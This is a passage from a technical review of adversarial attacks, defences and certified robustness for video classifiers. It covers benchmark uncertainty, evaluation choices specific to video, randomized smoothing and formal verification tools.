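TAdaFormer, a transformer that adapts how it combines frames, was the most robust. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that this way of combining frames makes it harder to manipulate, and note that attacks on it caused more visible distortion. But those attacks took 18.9 steps on average, close to the limit of 20, compared with 12.5 for UniFormerV2. Some may have reached the limit before succeeding, so a longer attack could narrow TAdaFormer's lead.

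TSM was 6.0 points less robust with non-local blocks than without them. This doesn't show that the blocks do harm. For accuracies p and q, each measured on n videos, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2845 \times 0.7155 + 0.2241 \times 0.7759}{100}} \approx 0.061.$$

The difference is therefore only about one standard error. Averaging over seven attacks doesn't reduce the standard error much, since they all use the same videos. Comparing the two models video by video would be more precise. Without that, it would take about 410 videos for this difference to reach two standard errors. Both networks also had ordinary training, so the comparison provides little evidence about denoising blocks in an adversarially trained network.

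Most of the ranking is similarly uncertain. The 19 models average about 25 percent robust accuracy, and only TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D differ from a model with that accuracy by more than two standard errors.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. Across all models without a defence, accuracy was between 3.8 and 9.2 percent under five of the attacks, but 65 and 67 percent under the other two. Including those two raises the mean from 6.8 to 23.7 percent. An attacker would choose the strongest attack, so the average makes the models look much safer than they are.

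The defence results combine all the models. I-FGSM, mentioned earlier, is closely related to PGD. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, and StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 67.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 63.5% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 71.4% |
| Flipping | 5.5% | 8.5% | 66.6% |
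| Temporal shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 67.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 61.8% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% | 61.8% |

Plinskiy and colleagues found that temporal shuffling made almost no difference under I-FGSM, although Hwang and colleagues had reported 94.1 percent for I3D against an attacker who ignored the shuffling. Most of this difference is probably because Plinskiy and colleagues ran adaptive attacks wherever they could compute or approximate gradients through the defence. They also used a budget twice as large, and Hwang and colleagues tested only videos that the classifier had labelled correctly.

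All ten listed defences change the video before it reaches the classifier, so none of them is a feature denoising block. The closest are the Gaussian blur, which smooths each frame, and the temporal median, which smooths each pixel over time. The blur didn't help under I-FGSM, and the temporal median lowered accuracy under all seven attacks. These results are a reason to be cautious about simple smoothing, but the filters act on pixels rather than features, and the classifiers weren't trained with them. The published results don't include VideoPure, although it is one of the listed defences.

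### Choices that matter for video

Reports of an image classifier's robust accuracy need to state at least the perturbation budget, the norm and a description of the attack. For video, several other choices can also change the measured accuracy without changing the classifier's robustness.

The attack and the test have to sample the same frames. If the attack perturbs one set of frames and the classifier then samples another at random, many of the perturbations end up in the wrong place or are never used. The network may look robust only for this reason. VCR-Bench avoids the problem by sampling the same frames every time.

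Researchers also need to state how the classifier combines clips, and whether the attack targets one clip or the whole video. Suppose a classifier averages the scores of ten clips, and the correct class leads by 3 points in each. If an attack on one clip turns its lead into a deficit of 20 points, the average lead is still (9 × 3 − 20)/10 = 0.7 points, so the video gets the right label. A classifier that used only the attacked clip would get it wrong. An attack that perturbed all ten clips could make both classifiers fail.

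The effect of a perturbation budget depends on clip length. An L-infinity budget of 4 allows the same maximum change to each value however long the clip is, but a longer clip gives the attacker more values to change. With an L2 budget for the whole clip, going from 16 to 64 frames quadruples the number of values, so an evenly spread perturbation can be only half as large at each value. If the L2 budget applies to each frame instead, the total norm allowed over the clip grows with the square root of the number of frames. A limit of 1 per frame allows a norm of 4 over 16 frames and 8 over 64. For sparse attacks, the budget also includes the number of frames the attacker may change.

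Robust accuracy also depends on whether the budget applies before or after resizing and normalisation, and on whether the accuracy covers all test videos or only those the network classified correctly before the attack. A network with 60 percent clean accuracy that keeps half of its correct labels under attack has a robust accuracy of 30 percent over all test videos and 50 percent over those it classified correctly before the attack.

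### Guaranteed robustness

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the label. Certificates exist for video classifiers, but they cover only small perturbations.

Randomised smoothing is the method that scales best to large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label:

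1. Make n copies of the clip and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy and count the labels.
3. Compute a cautious lower estimate p of the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label.
4. If p is above one half, return that label with the certified radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, give no answer.

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p = 0.9, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28, and with σ = 0.25 this gives R = 0.32. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.32 can change the label of this smoothed classifier, apart from a small chance that the estimate p was too high. The guarantee doesn't apply to the original network without the noise.

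*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a certified accuracy of 49 percent on ImageNet for perturbations with an L2 norm below 127/255 (about 0.5). In *Smooth-Reduce* (2022), Joshi, Pham and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101. They describe the certified radii as still somewhat low, and far below those for images. Adding noise often caused what they call catastrophic losses of accuracy, even though the networks had been trained on noisy videos.

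Memory limits also forced them to use only 1,000 noisy copies per video, compared with 100,000 for images, and this caps the radius. They allowed a failure probability of 0.00001. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the cautious estimate is

$$p = 0.00001^{1/1000} \approx 0.9885,$$

which gives a radius of about 2.3σ. Their largest σ was 1, so no certificate could exceed 2.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 16-frame clip of 112 × 112 pixels by a single intensity level already has an L2 norm of 3.0. Changing them all by 4 levels, as in the usual PGD test, has a norm of about 12. These certificates therefore can't confirm any of the L-infinity results for such clips.

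Joshi and colleagues obtained larger radii by taking overlapping sections of 64 or 128 frames from each video, adding separate noise to each section and combining the predictions. But their proof appears to have a gap that doesn't affect ordinary smoothing, so the published radii for the combined method may be too large. An attacker who changes one frame changes it in every section that contains it, while the noise differs between sections. If a frame appears in four sections, the same change has up to twice the L2 norm when measured across all of them, so the guaranteed radius for the original video should be reduced by up to half.

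Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, looked for the smallest change to a video's optical flow that would change the label given by an image network followed by a recurrent one. They divided the space of possible flows into a fine grid and used a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the network's scores could change between grid points. One search raised a lower bound, below which no change alters the label, while another lowered an upper bound by finding successful attacks.

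For one video of a hammer throw, the lower bound reached an L2 norm of 52.95 after 1,000 rounds, while the smallest successful attack found had a norm of 5,670.31. The true limit could be anywhere between these values, which differ by a factor of more than 100. The norms measure changes in optical flow, so they can't be compared with pixel budgets. The method is also slow, taking about 30 minutes per frame just to compute the gradient for the upper bound.

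Formal verification can instead handle the L-infinity budgets that most attacks use. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a tool that follows a whole set of possible videos through the network at once. It represents the set as

$$x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad |\alpha_i| \le \epsilon,$$

where c is the original clip and each $v_i$ is one direction in which the attacker may change it. If the correct class has the highest score for every member of the final set, no allowed perturbation can change the label. The tool supports 3D convolution and pooling, including networks such as C3D and I3D.

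Convolutions are easy to analyse exactly because they transform c and each $v_i$ separately. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, is harder. If a value can be either positive or negative within the set, an exact analysis has to split the set in two. Twenty such values can produce more than a million pieces, and the first convolution in 3D ResNet-18 outputs about 3.2 million values for a 16-frame clip.

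The tool can avoid the splitting by using a larger, simpler set that contains the true one. Its guarantees remain valid, but it may fail to certify a safe video. Alternatively, it can sample perturbations and give a probabilistic guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues present their experiments as showing that the methods work, not as testing how far each one scales.
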